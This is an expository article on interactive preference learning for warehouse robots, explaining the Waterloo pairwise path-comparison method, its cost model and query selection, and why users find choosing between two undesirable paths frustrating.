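# Pairwise path choices in interactive preference learning when both paths are undesirable

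## Learning what a user wants from choices between two paths

Interactive preference learning is a way to learn how a person wants a robot to behave by having them choose between examples of behaviour. Planning software proposes two ways of doing a job, the person picks the one they prefer, and the software uses the answer to correct its estimate of what the person cares about before it proposes the next pair. Researchers have tried this on robot arms, simulated cars, video games and mobile robots that move material around factories and warehouses.

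Learning from a choice between two paths can go wrong when the user dislikes both. Suppose a warehouse robot has to drive from its charging area to the far end of an assembly line. The user, who is in charge of the warehouse but isn't a roboticist, has marked a map of the building with one-way roads, zones where the robot must halve its speed, and areas it should avoid. The user is then shown two paths. Path A takes 50 seconds and cuts through an area marked to avoid. Path B takes 56 seconds, runs the wrong way along a one-way road, and then crosses a slow zone at full speed. The user likes neither path but can only say which is better.

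The times are hypothetical, but the set-up comes from Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), who tested such a system with 31 people in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*. Their interface drew both paths on the map and listed how long each one took and which rules it broke.

### Why ask for comparisons at all

Robots that learn or plan usually work from a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour (or a cost function, the same thing with the sign flipped). Users usually can't write down a formula for what they want, so the robot has to learn it indirectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to express either task as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often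 produces a robot that scores well without doing what the person wanted.

The obstacle in the warehouse is that the user would have to decide how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to keep the robot out of the pedestrian area, and then do the same for every other rule on the map. Participants in the Waterloo study drew between 10 and 38 rules each.

The user could also show the robot what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a demonstration, assuming that the demonstration is close to the best the person could want. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that this assumption rarely holds because remote control is awkward, robots have many joints to manage at once, and people have limited attention. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that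 people struggle to demonstrate robot arm motions and aggressive driving manoeuvres. Argall (2026) describes people with severe motor impairments who may steer a six-jointed arm through a one-dimensional sip-and-puff interface, so that their motions reflect the limits of the interface rather than what they meant.

These arguments are weaker for a warehouse vehicle, which most people could drive along a corridor by remote control. But a demonstration is still limited by what the demonstrator knows. Someone might steer the robot along the long legal route only because they don't know how much time the shortcut would save, and the demonstration wouldn't show this.

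Choosing between two paths takes a user little effort. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) gives the standard question: "do you prefer trajectory A or B?" Showing a user two paths and asking this is called a *pairwise query*. The contractors who compared short video clips for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* took three to five seconds per answer on average. Christiano and his colleagues found comparisons easier for people than numerical scores, though only "in some domains". Wilde and colleagues showed only two paths at a time because choosing among many is more demanding.

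Each answer gives the robot very little information. A demonstration shows what the person would do at every moment of the task, whereas a comparison, as Bıyık notes, shows only which of two finished trajectories the person prefers. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient for this reason, and they have the learner start from demonstrations. Learning from comparisons therefore depends heavily on asking good questions.

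### What a path costs

To learn from a choice, the software needs a model of how the user chooses. The 2018 paper *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction*, by Wilde, Kulić and Stephen Smith, sets out the Waterloo model, which has only a few parts.

The map is a network of points joined by short steps, each with a travel time. One test map had 3,646 points and 12,456 steps. A *constraint* is a rule the user sets for the robot's movement, such as an area to avoid, a speed limit or a one-way road. The planner treats a constraint as the set of steps that would break the rule. Each of these steps on a path counts as one *violation*, so a path that takes ten steps inside a forbidden area violates that constraint ten times. To represent a speed limit, the network has two parallel steps between connected points in the slow zone. One is at the reduced speed, and the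 other is at full speed, which is quicker but counts as a violation.

Every constraint also has a *weight*, the number of seconds of travel time the robot must save to justify one violation. A weight of 4 means the user would let the robot take one forbidden step to save at least four seconds. The purpose of the questions is to narrow down this number, which the user never states and may not know.

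The *path cost* adds these up:

C(P) = t(P) + Σₖ φₖ(P) · wₖ

Here t(P) is the travel time of path P in seconds, φₖ(P) is the number of times P violates constraint k, and wₖ is the weight of that constraint. The weights are also in seconds, so the weighted violations can be added to the travel time without scaling. In the model, the user prefers the path with the lower cost.

Take Path A from the opening example. It lasts 50 seconds and spends three steps in the area to avoid. If the user's weight for that area is 4 seconds, then

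C(A) = 50 + 3 × 4 = 62 seconds.

Path B lasts 56 seconds. If it includes two steps against the one-way road, each with a weight of 2, and one step at full speed through the slow zone, with a weight of 3, its cost is 56 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 63 seconds. Path A's cost is one second lower, so the model predicts that the user will choose A. The cost of a route that breaks no rules is its travel time. If the best such route takes 70 seconds, this user would prefer either of the two disliked paths to it.

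The 2020 version of the model allows negative weights, because a user who draws a road wants the robot to use it as well as to avoid driving against the traffic. A one-way road becomes two constraints, a reward for going with the traffic and a penalty for going against it, and a two-way road becomes four. A user can therefore sensibly prefer a slower path that breaks a rule to a faster one that breaks none, if the slower path stays on a road the user likes.

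The counts φₖ are an example of *features*, the wider literature's term for measurable properties of a path, such as its speed or the number of times it breaks a given constraint. Much of the field, including the Waterloo group, models the user's cost or reward as a weighted sum of features. This weighted sum is more a convenient assumption than a finding about people. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Kochenderfer and Sadigh, 2020) replaces it with a more flexible statistical model. Wilde and Kulić concede that real users will sometimes contradict their earlier choices, which Wilde and Kulić's formula doesn't allow for.

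### Why people accept violations of their own rules

Users are asked whether the robot can break rules they drew a few minutes earlier because they drew those rules without seeing the drawbacks. In *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, Blidaru, Smith and Kulić write that people make such rules so that the robot will be more predictable or behave as they expect. These reasons concern a place on the map, but the drawbacks affect whichever trips would have passed through it.

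Wilde and Kulić illustrate this with a small industrial map that has two one-way roads, a speed limit zone and several areas to avoid. The path that obeys every rule takes 62 seconds, while a path that crosses one of the avoided areas takes 46. Few people would guess from the map that avoiding a single area accounts for a quarter of the travel time, and on a different trip avoiding it might add no time at all. Rules also interact, since closing one aisle adds little time while a parallel one stays open but much more once the user has closed that one too.

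The 2018 simulations are consistent with this. Wilde and Kulić gave artificial users random weights and compared the path cost of the obedient route with that of the best route their method found. For users with low weights, the improvement averaged about 25% with five constraints and 38% with twenty. For users whose weights ranged much higher, it averaged 8% and 15%. The gain from breaking some rules therefore grows with the number of rules, even for people who mind breaking them a good deal. The artificial users choose exactly as the formula predicts, but the study with real participants also found room for improvement. Trips under the rules that people had drawn took on average 1.81 times as long as trips with no rules, and 30 of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative to the path that followed their own rules.

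Wilde and colleagues consider constraints that are not mandatory, which excludes rules the robot must never break, such as safety regulations. For the remaining rules, the weight represents how large a benefit the user would need to accept a violation. Most users only discover that they would accept one when they see the benefit.

### Where the method comes from

Comparison-based learning for robots took shape in the early 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites papers from 2011 onwards in its related-work section. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues asked for preferences between whole trajectories in small problems where they could write the features by hand, and Wilson and colleagues tested a similar scheme on synthetic answers.

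In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues had the software generate its own questions, designed to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, and tested this on simulated driving and then on people. The same year, Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's choices between clips, without using hand-written features. Their method performed well on Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

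The Waterloo work began the following year with the more practical problem of letting untrained staff set up a robot. Blidaru and colleagues built the drawing interface and studied how novices used it, while Wilde and Kulić supplied the learning method and tested it in simulation on the layouts of real facilities. The main difference from the earlier work is that users create the features by drawing rules, whereas Sadigh and colleagues fixed five features in advance. As a result, no two users have quite the same set, and a busy map can produce dozens of features.

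*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) then added a probabilistic version that tolerates inconsistent answers, and called for user studies. The 2020 study was one, but it used the older model, which treats every answer as accurate. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) changed how the software selects its questions, and Wilde's doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, ended the series that same year. The batch method of 2024 still used the pairwise query as its basic unit.

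Most people who tried the Waterloo system liked it, but some reported frustration when both paths contained behaviour they disliked and they had to pick "the lesser of two evils". We need to explain why a choice that takes a few seconds bothers people and what the robot fails to learn about their rules from it.

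## How the robot picks the two paths and learns from the answer

Part of the explanation is how the software chooses which two paths to show. One is always the path the user has preferred so far. The software searches for the other among the paths that could still be better.

### The loop

The method that Wilde, Kulić and Smith published in 2018 starts from a path that breaks none of the user's rules. To find it, the software gives every rule a weight so high that no shortcut could make up for breaking it. A weight equal to the travel time of the fastest path that breaks no rules is enough, because any path that breaks a rule then has a higher total of travel time and penalties.

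This strict path is the first *current best path*, meaning the path the user has preferred so far for that trip. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a combination of weights that fits all the user's answers so far and plans the path that would be best under those weights. The path has to differ from earlier ones in its travel time or its violations.
2. It shows this alternative beside the current best path, with the travel time and violations of each.
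3. The user picks one, which becomes (or stays) the current best path.
4. The software rules out every combination of weights under which the user would have picked the other path.

The loop stops when step 1 finds nothing new or the software reaches its question limit. Until then, the robot can drive the current best path, so the user can answer whenever it suits them.

Step 4 is where the learning happens. Suppose the user chooses path P and rejects path Q. In the model this means that C(P) ≤ C(Q). Writing out both path costs and collecting the travel times on one side gives

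Σₖ (φₖ(P) − φₖ(Q)) · wₖ ≤ t(Q) − t(P)

The right-hand side is the time that P saves. The left-hand side is the weight of P's violations minus the weight of Q's. In the opening example, a user who chose Path A over Path B would give the inequality 3·w(avoid) − 2·w(one-way) − w(slow) ≤ 6. The weights assumed there (4, 2 and 3 seconds) satisfy it because 12 − 4 − 3 = 5, but many other weights do too.

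With two constraints, every combination of weights is a point in a square. Each answer divides the square with a straight line, and the robot keeps only the points on one side. With twenty constraints, the square becomes a twenty-dimensional box and the line becomes a flat surface, but the arithmetic is the same. The region on one side of such a surface is a half-space. The *feasible set* is the part of the box left after all the user's answers so far. It contains every combination of weights consistent with those answers.

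The 2018 version also accepts a tie. If the user finds two paths equally good, the weights must lie on the line, which narrows them down more than a preference does. Participants in the 2020 study chose one of the two paths.

### A worked example

Wilde, Kulić and Smith illustrate the loop on a small map with two areas to avoid, each of which covers a single step. Every step takes one unit of time, which we can call a second. Three paths matter:

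| Path | Travel time | Violations of rule 1 | Violations of rule 2 | Path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 + w₁ + w₂ |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 + w₁ |

Path 0 is the strict path. Its travel time sets the upper limit for both weights, so the feasible set starts as a square with sides of 8. The software tries setting both weights to zero, which makes path 1 the best, and shows path 1 beside path 0. The user prefers path 1, so its cost can't be higher than 8. This means 4 + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 8, or w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4, which removes seven-eighths of the square.

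Next, the software shows path 2 beside path 1. The user prefers path 2, which is two seconds slower but stays out of the second area. This choice implies 6 + w₁ ≤ 4 + w₁ + w₂, so the software obtains w₂ ≥ 2. The first weight cancels because both paths cross the first area once.

The feasible set is now a small triangle with corners at (0, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 2). Staying out of the second area could still be worth two seconds to the user or four, and the user may not mind the first area at all. The software can choose a path for this trip without resolving either question. Everywhere in the triangle, w₁ is at most 2, so path 2 is at least as good as path 0, and w₂ is at least 2, so path 2 is at least as good as path 1.

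If the user had kept path 0 in the first question, the inequality would have been reversed to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 4. Path 0 would then have stayed on screen beside the next alternative.

### Why the loop must end

The software can stop before it determines the weights because many weights lead to the same path. Weights that give the same best path form an *equivalence region*. In the example, weights of 1 and 3 belong to the same region as weights of 0.5 and 2.5, since path 2 is best under both. Wilde, Kulić and Smith count two routes as the same path if they have the same travel time and the same violations, because their model doesn't distinguish between them.

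Each preference removes at least one whole region. If the user prefers P to Q, any weights that make Q the best path must be wrong, because they would make Q at least as good as P. A map has a finite number of routes that never repeat a step, so it also has a finite number of regions. The software therefore eventually runs out of alternatives, leaving only weights that produce the path the user likes best.

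The software can check the corners of the feasible set to see whether it has reached that point. A path's cost is a linear function of the weights, so a path that is best at every corner is also best everywhere between them.

This guarantee is limited in practice. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the map, although the simulated users needed far fewer questions than that. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of answers, so the researchers capped the search at 50 steps. The proof also assumes that the user always answers according to the formula.

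### The minimum-weight search

In step 1, many combinations of weights usually fit the answers so far. Wilde, Kulić and Smith compared two ways for the software to choose among them. The simpler one moves from corner to corner of the feasible set, starting at the weights behind the current best path. Many of these moves leave the path unchanged because many rules on a busy map don't affect a particular trip.

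The other is the *minimum-weight search*, which assumes that the user minds violations as little as their answers allow. It finds the feasible weights with the smallest total and plans a path with them. If the user has already seen that path, the software takes each rule the path breaks and looks for feasible weights that make that rule as important as possible while keeping the other weights low. If that also fails, the software falls back on moving from corner to corner.

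This search can produce the two questions in the worked example. Before any answers, the weights with the smallest total are zero for both rules, which gives path 1. They are still zero after the first answer, so the software would only find path 1 again. Path 1 breaks both rules, so the software can try raising either weight. Raising the second as far as w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4 permits gives weights of 0 and 4. Path 2 then has a cost of 6, while paths 0 and 1 both have a cost of 8, so path 2 is the next alternative.

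In simulations with random weights, the minimum-weight search had found the better path after two questions in 27% of trials, and the corner search in 10%. The rest were ties. The minimum-weight search does better because its early questions include paths that break many rules. If the user accepts such a path, the software gets an upper limit on the sum of those rules' weights, as it did with w₁ + w₂ ≤ 4.

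The first question offers the most extreme alternative because the user hasn't answered anything yet, so the minimum-weight search sets every penalty to zero. The software plans that path as though the user had drawn no areas to avoid, set no speed limits, and didn't mind the robot driving against the traffic.

In the 2018 version, the first alternative is the fastest path through the building. The 2020 version also rewards the robot for using roads by giving them negative weights, and choosing the weights with the smallest total makes these rewards as strong as possible. Wilde and colleagues limit each reward to slightly less than the travel time of the road's shortest step, because with a larger reward the robot could keep lowering its cost by driving in circles. The first alternative in the 2020 version therefore ignores all the penalty rules but still strongly favours roads.

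### Choosing which trip to ask about

A warehouse robot makes many different trips under the same rules. The 2020 version represents these trips as a list of tasks, each with a start and a destination. All tasks share one feasible set because the model gives a constraint the same weight wherever the robot is heading. An answer about the trip from the charging area to the assembly line can therefore change the robot's route from the loading docks to storage, even if the user is never asked about that second trip. Wilde and colleagues call this passive learning.

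With several tasks, the software also has to choose which one to ask about. It runs the minimum-weight search for each task and asks about the one whose alternative path saves the most travel time compared with that task's current best path. Doing this for every task would be slow. In the 2018 simulations, finding a new set of weights for a single trip took between 23 and 54 seconds on average, depending on the number of rules and how much the users minded breaking them. In the user study, the software considered only five randomly drawn tasks before each question.

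As a result, the first few questions usually show two very different paths. The paths become more alike as the feasible set shrinks and fewer large savings remain.

Participants answered at most 20 questions, which didn't always narrow the possibilities to one path per task. Wilde and colleagues chose the final routes using the feasible weights with the *largest* total. They call this conservative because it keeps each rule as important as the answers allow. The software therefore gives users' rules less weight when it looks for alternatives to show them than when it sets the robot's final routes.

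### How both paths come to be undesirable

Wilde and colleagues don't say whether the pairs that frustrated users came from the way the software selects paths. The following explanation is an inference from the algorithm.

The first question about a trip compares the strict path, which breaks no rules but may be a long detour, with one planned without any penalties. Wilde, Kulić and Smith note that violations bring the largest improvements when obeying every rule forces the robot into large detours. Task selection makes such cases more likely because it targets the trip with the most time to save, often one where the user's rules cause a long detour. The user then has to choose between a path that is too slow and one that may cut through several areas they marked.

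Even the strict path may break a rule. The 2018 method assumes that some path follows every rule, but users can draw rules that block every route to a destination. The initial paths in the 2020 study follow the rules only "if possible".

Once the user has accepted an alternative, it stays on screen for the next question about the same trip. In the 2018 version, every weight is a penalty, so a path that breaks no rules is scored by its travel time alone. The strict path is the fastest such path, so no slower one can be the best under any weights, and the software will never propose one. Every alternative to the strict path therefore breaks at least one rule, and after the user has rejected the strict path, every later question about that trip must show two paths that break rules. In the second question of the worked example, paths 1 and 2 both cross the first area.

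Road rewards weaken this argument for the 2020 version, because an alternative can differ from the strict path just by using a road less, without breaking any penalty rule. The software also moves between tasks and starts each new one from its strict path. Still, participants on average rejected the strict path at some point in 62% of the tasks they saw. Any further question about one of those tasks paired a path they had already accepted as a compromise with another candidate.

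Users don't always mind when a path breaks a rule. Once they see how much time following the rule adds, they may stop caring about it, in which case its weight is close to zero and the accepted path may suit them well. But the selection method doesn't distinguish these users from those who accepted the path reluctantly. It chooses pairs based on the weights it hasn't ruled out and the time it could save, without estimating whether the user will find either path acceptable. Researchers have since proposed other ways to select pairs.

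### When users don't answer consistently

In the 2018 model, a single mistaken answer removes the user's true weights from the feasible set, and no later answer can bring them back. In the 2020 study, 4 of the 31 participants gave answers about different tasks that no single combination of weights could satisfy. More participants may have been inconsistent, since a mistaken answer doesn't always empty the feasible set.

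The usual remedy is to assume that people choose the better path only with some probability. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* describes the softmax function as a common way to model this. For two paths it reduces to the logistic choice model:

Probability of choosing P over Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (C(Q) − C(P))))

The probability is one half when the two costs are equal, and it approaches one as the difference grows. β sets how quickly it rises. In the opening example, Path A has a cost one second lower than Path B, so with β = 1 the user would choose Path A 73% of the time. If the difference were five seconds, the user would choose it 99% of the time. Bıyık also uses the probit model, which has a similar S-shaped curve taken from the normal distribution.

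The appropriate value of β depends on the units of cost. If we measured the same costs in minutes and left β at 1, the one-second difference would become a sixtieth of a minute, and the predicted choice between Paths A and B would be close to 50/50. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), Wilde, Kulić and Smith point out this problem and propose a model that avoids it. In their model, the user picks the lower-cost path with probability p, called the user's accuracy, which only has to be greater than one half. It can vary with the pair, as in the logistic model, or stay constant. They used a logistic-style model to simulate some of their users, but their learning method doesn't depend on it.

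The software now keeps a probability for each equivalence region, instead of cutting weights away, and updates it after every answer. It multiplies the probability by p if the whole region agrees with the answer, by 1 − p if the whole region disagrees, and by one half if the line runs through the region. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the three paths in the worked example are the only ones, all three regions start out equally likely, and the user's accuracy is 90%. After the user prefers path 1 to path 0, the probabilities are 60% for path 1, 33% for path 2 and 7% for path 0. After the user prefers path 2 to path 1, they are 76% for path 2, 15% for path 1 and 8% for path 0. The 2018 method would have ruled out paths 0 and 1 by this point, but the probabilistic method still gives them some probability in case one of the answers was a mistake.

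This makes the method more tolerant of mistakes, although they still slow it down. In simulations with 30 questions and one wrong answer in ten, the software gave the correct region a probability of at least 60% in 80% of trials. With one wrong answer in five, it settled on the correct region in only 42%. An error of 0.1 in either direction in the software's estimate of the user's accuracy made little difference. Assuming a constant accuracy wastes some information, because the software gives an answer about two nearly equal paths as much weight as an answer about an obvious choice.

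The probabilistic version changes little about the problem of two undesirable paths. Every question still includes the current best path, and the software chooses the alternative that it expects to rule out the most. Wilde notes in his thesis that a search free to choose both paths would be mathematically guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of what the best possible search could. Keeping the current best path in every question gives up that guarantee so that the robot always has an approved path to drive. The probabilistic version can also show users a path they have already rejected, because no path's probability ever drops to zero.

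None of these models accounts for how bad the two paths are overall. The inequality and the logistic formula use only the difference between the two costs, and the constant-accuracy model uses only which cost is lower. Adding 100 seconds' worth of violations to both paths would not change the predicted choice. The software therefore handles a choice between two bad paths the same way as a choice between two good ones.

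## Why users find the choice frustrating

Some participants in the 2020 user study disliked being asked to choose between two bad paths. The evidence is written comments, so its reliability depends on what the participants did and what the researchers recorded.

### The 2020 study

Wilde and colleagues recruited 31 people through mailing lists. Of these, 21 had never seen the system and 10 had used it once before, for example in the pilot phase. Twenty-four belonged to the University of Waterloo's Faculty of Engineering, and only six reported any background in robot motion or urban planning.

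A session took about an hour. Participants watched a video about the interface, practised drawing rules on a small map and steered the simulated robot. They then received the main map, adapted from a real facility, with loading docks, storage, break rooms, an assembly line and areas busy with pedestrians. They were told that the robot could avoid obstacles and find its way without any traffic rules, so they could draw as few as they liked. They drew an average of 21 each.

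Participants then chose between paths in up to 20 pairs. Clicking on a path highlighted it in colour, along with the outline of every area whose rule it broke. The list of broken rules covered only penalties, so a path that didn't use a road the participant had drawn was not listed as breaking a rule unless it also went against the traffic. The software also asked how acceptable the two paths in each pair were and, with every third pair, the reason for the choice. Finally, participants drove the robot by remote control again and filled in a longer questionnaire.

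On average, participants accepted the alternative path in 44% of the questions. People who had drawn more rules tended to accept alternatives on a larger share of their tasks (a rank correlation of 0.51). This pattern disappeared among the repeat users, who seem to have had a better idea of the drawbacks of their rules.

The questions did make the robot faster. The revised rules cut the average trip from 1.81 to 1.55 times its length without any rules, a reduction of about 14%. The spread between participants halved, and trips shortened most for those whose rules had slowed the robot most.

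The robot also became a little less predictable. Wilde and colleagues measured this by how many ways forward with similarly low path costs the robot has at each point on the map. On a scale where a map without rules scores 1, the average rose from 0.88 to 0.91. This is a loss for users who drew rules to make the robot predictable, and the path cost does not include it.

Participants rated the system on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The median score was 75, but two very low scores pulled the mean down to 69. Wilde and colleagues cite an average of 75 for graphical interfaces in a large collection of such surveys. The score covers the whole system, including the drawing tools, so a participant could rate it highly and still have hated some of the pairs of paths.

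After each main stage, participants rated from 1 to 10 how well they had specified the robot's behaviour. The average ratings stayed between 7.5 and 7.9, even though the learning stage had just shown many participants that their rules made the robot less efficient. Blidaru (2019) concludes in *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks* that inexperienced users have trouble assessing their own performance. People with many constraints were an exception and tended to judge their rules more harshly after answering the questions.

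### What participants complained about

Wilde and colleagues report, based on free-text comments, that users "occasionally expressed frustration" at having to select the lesser of two evils. They don't say how many users complained or how many pairs provoked complaints.

A second group of comments concerned alternatives that broke both a minor and a major rule. Some participants had rejected such a path although they would have accepted the minor violation alone, and the software couldn't infer this from their answer. Suppose an alternative saves 20 seconds by speeding through an empty slow zone and then cutting across a busy pedestrian area. A participant who would gladly let the robot speed must still reject the whole path to keep it away from the pedestrians.

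The second complaint often overlaps with the first, but it can arise when only one path is bad. The participant who turns down the shortcut may be content with the other path and still be annoyed that the good part of the shortcut was rejected along with the rest. An option to reject both paths would let people express the first complaint, but the second requires a way to comment on part of a path.

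Almost half the participants wanted to change their rules during the questioning. Wilde and colleagues think this shows that people found it hard to picture how their rules would together affect the robot. They suggest showing the robot's behaviour while people are still drawing, and Wilde adds in his thesis that users could edit their rules later.

Some of these requests may have a simpler reason. A participant who notices that they drew an area to avoid slightly too wide, blocking an aisle they meant to leave open, will want to move its edge. Answering questions can reduce the area's weight but can't change its shape, so the participant would have to choose between a long detour and a path marked as a violation. Wilde and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

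The acceptability ratings could have settled much of this. With up to 20 questions each, the 31 participants could have rated as many as 620 pairs, enough to work out how often both paths were unacceptable and whether such pairs became more common after a participant had given up the strict path. Neither the article nor the chapter on the study in Wilde's thesis reports the ratings. The learning method didn't use them either, so rating both paths as unacceptable had no effect on which pair the participant saw next, which may have been irritating in itself.

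The study also had no comparison group. Every participant answered the same kind of question, chosen in the same way, and nobody could reject both paths or explain a choice in a form the software could learn from. We therefore can't tell how much of the frustration came from bad pairs and how much came from answering 20 questions, with pop-up questionnaires in between, towards the end of an hour-long session. People who dislike both paths might well answer carelessly, but the study doesn't report whether the four participants with contradictory answers were among the frustrated ones.

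Still, the complaint is believable because some participants raised it without being asked whether they minded choosing between bad paths. It also fits what psychologists have found about unpleasant choices in general.

### Choosing between two things one wants to avoid

In *A Dynamic Theory of Personality* (1935), the psychologist Kurt Lewin described a child who must either do a task they dislike or accept a punishment. The child wants to avoid both, so they try to escape the situation altogether, and the adult has to block the way out for the threat to work. Psychologists call this an avoidance-avoidance conflict. When both options are attractive, the child has no reason to escape because either one brings something good.

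Choosing between two undesirable options is harder than choosing between two desirable ones. Arkoff (1957), in *Resolution of Approach-Approach and Avoidance-Avoidance Conflicts*, asked people which of two good personal qualities they would rather have more of, and which they would rather have less of. Participants took longer to answer the second kind of question, although the qualities were the same.

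A choice between two rule-breaking paths is a mild version of this. Participants in the Waterloo study directed a simulated robot in a warehouse where none of them had to work, and nothing bad happened to them. A real warehouse manager might find the choice more upsetting, because people could get hurt or complain. The manager might equally find it routine, since managers make such compromises all day.

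The choice is also harder when the two options are close in value. In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (1997), Dhar found that shoppers were more likely to put off a purchase when the products were about equally attractive. Paths A and B from the opening example had costs of 62 and 63 seconds, so the user has almost no reason to prefer either one. Choosing between paths with costs of 62 and 90 seconds should be easier, even if the user dislikes both.

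The features the two paths share may also affect how frustrating the choice is. Houston, Sherman and Baker (1991), in *Feature Matching, Unique Features, and the Dynamics of the Choice Process*, proposed that people comparing two options largely ignore shared features and concentrate on the ones that differ. In their experiments, people were less satisfied after choosing between options with the same good features and different bad ones than after choosing between options with the same bad features and different good ones.

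For paths, this would mean that a *shared violation*, where both paths break the same rule to the same extent, bothers users less than two different violations of similar importance. The choice is easy when both paths cross the pedestrian area once and one is ten seconds faster. If one path crosses the pedestrian area and the other goes the wrong way down a one-way road, the user has to weigh one fault against another. The Waterloo screen may have encouraged people to think in terms of faults, because it showed only each path's duration and the rules it broke.

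### Having to answer

Like Lewin's child, people who face a difficult choice often want to get away from it, and do so if they can. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop offered a popular Sony model for $99, 34% said they would wait to learn more about the various models. When it also offered a top-of-the-range Aiwa for $169, 46% said they would wait. The second bargain made people less likely to buy anything, apparently because they couldn't easily decide between the two.

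Both offers in the experiment were good, so it shows that conflict alone is enough to make people put off a decision. When both options are bad, people have a further reason to put it off, because neither option is worth having.

Participants in the Waterloo study couldn't put off the decision. The closest they could come to declining was keeping the current best path, which they did in 56% of the questions. We don't know how many of those answers expressed a real preference and how many meant "neither, so leave it as it is". The software records both as a preference for the current path.

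Removing the option to decline can also change what people choose. *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (Dhar and Simonson, 2003) compared people who had to pick a product with people who could decline. Being able to decline reduced the relative share of products that were average on every dimension. Apparently, some people who pick an average product when they have to choose would rather have nothing. If users treat paths the same way, a forced choice could make compromise paths look more popular than they are.

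There is still a good argument for requiring a choice. The robot has to get to the assembly line, and declining to choose doesn't create a better route. If the only options are a long detour, a trip through the pedestrian area and a drive against the traffic, the user has to pick the least bad one. A learning method that let users avoid every unpleasant trade-off couldn't learn how they want the robot to behave when it can't avoid one.

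A user looking at two bad paths doesn't know whether a better one exists, because the software may not have shown it yet. In the worked example on the small map, the path the user liked best only appeared in the second question. A user might accept the choice as necessary if they knew that no better path existed, but they would have good reason to be annoyed if they suspected that one did. The Waterloo interface didn't show users whether there was a better path.

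### After the choice

People generally like to choose for themselves and are usually happier with what they get when they can. *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing* (Botti and Iyengar, 2004) describes an exception. In one experiment, some people chose a yogurt flavour and others were assigned one. The choosers were more satisfied than the others when the flavours were appealing, but less satisfied when they were unappealing. Even so, people expected to prefer choosing in both cases.

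One explanation is that choosing makes people feel responsible for the result, which is unpleasant when the result is bad. Someone who picks the path through the pedestrian area has approved it, whereas someone who discovers that the robot drives there can blame the robot. The Waterloo system may strengthen this feeling, because a path the user reluctantly accepted becomes the robot's route and reappears in the next question about the same trip.

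If this applies to robots, users who had to choose between many pairs of bad paths should be less happy with the final routes than users who received the same routes without having to choose. Wilde and colleagues didn't test this. They had participants rate their own rules and the system, but not the finished routes.

All of these explanations come from research on other kinds of decision, mostly about hypothetical purchases and small consumer goods. The 2020 study neither varied whether the two paths were bad nor let some participants decline, so it can't establish whether conflict, the inability to decline or a feeling of responsibility contributed most to the frustration. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing people pairs with equal differences in cost, making both paths good in some pairs and bad in others, and giving half the participants a button for rejecting both paths.

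### Workload in later studies

Later studies of preference learning have measured frustration more directly, but not specifically for pairs in which both options are bad. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with separate scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared three ways for an assistive robot to learn what a person with paralysis wants. Participants watched recorded videos of a robot and expressed their preferences through a questionnaire, through pairwise comparisons and in their own words. The order of the three methods varied between participants. Using their own words was less of a burden for participants than pairwise comparison on every scale measured, including frustration.

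The comparison between language and the questionnaire was less clear. Language took about two minutes longer but was less demanding mentally and physically. Which method did better on effort and frustration depended on whether the researchers included one particular participant, so the sample is too small to put much weight on modest differences. Language had a larger and more consistent advantage over pairwise comparison.

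This supports the Waterloo participants who wanted to say more than "this one". It doesn't show that bad pairs caused their frustration, because people may find comparisons tiresome for other reasons, such as having to watch two videos for every answer. Wilde and colleagues mention a 24-person study in which Krening and Feigh (2018) found that people considered advising a learning system on what to do more effective than criticising what it had done. Choosing between two bad paths is closer to criticism, since the user can only indicate which one is worse.

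The way the software selects pairs also affects the burden on users. In *CRED* (2026), participants reported a lower workload with one selection method than with two others, even though they answered six pairwise queries per task with each method.

*User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*, by Gucsi, Tuyen and colleagues, describes software that estimates a person's frustration from recent interactions and uses the estimate when learning preferences and making decisions. None of the Waterloo methods accounts for frustration in this way. They limit the number of questions but treat the twentieth like the first, even if the user disliked both paths in the previous five.

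### Whether users can see the robot learning

A person may put up with a few bad pairs if the next ones are better. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out that a common way of selecting questions doesn't show users better options over time. They had people rank robot movements, which they modeled as repeatedly picking the best one from a shrinking set.

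The common method is to ask the question with the highest *information gain*, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce the software's uncertainty. Showing very different movements helps because the user can easily tell them apart. But the method doesn't consider whether the movements are good or bad. Even if 20 answers have established that the user hates fast handovers, the software may still show one because the comparison would provide information about something else.

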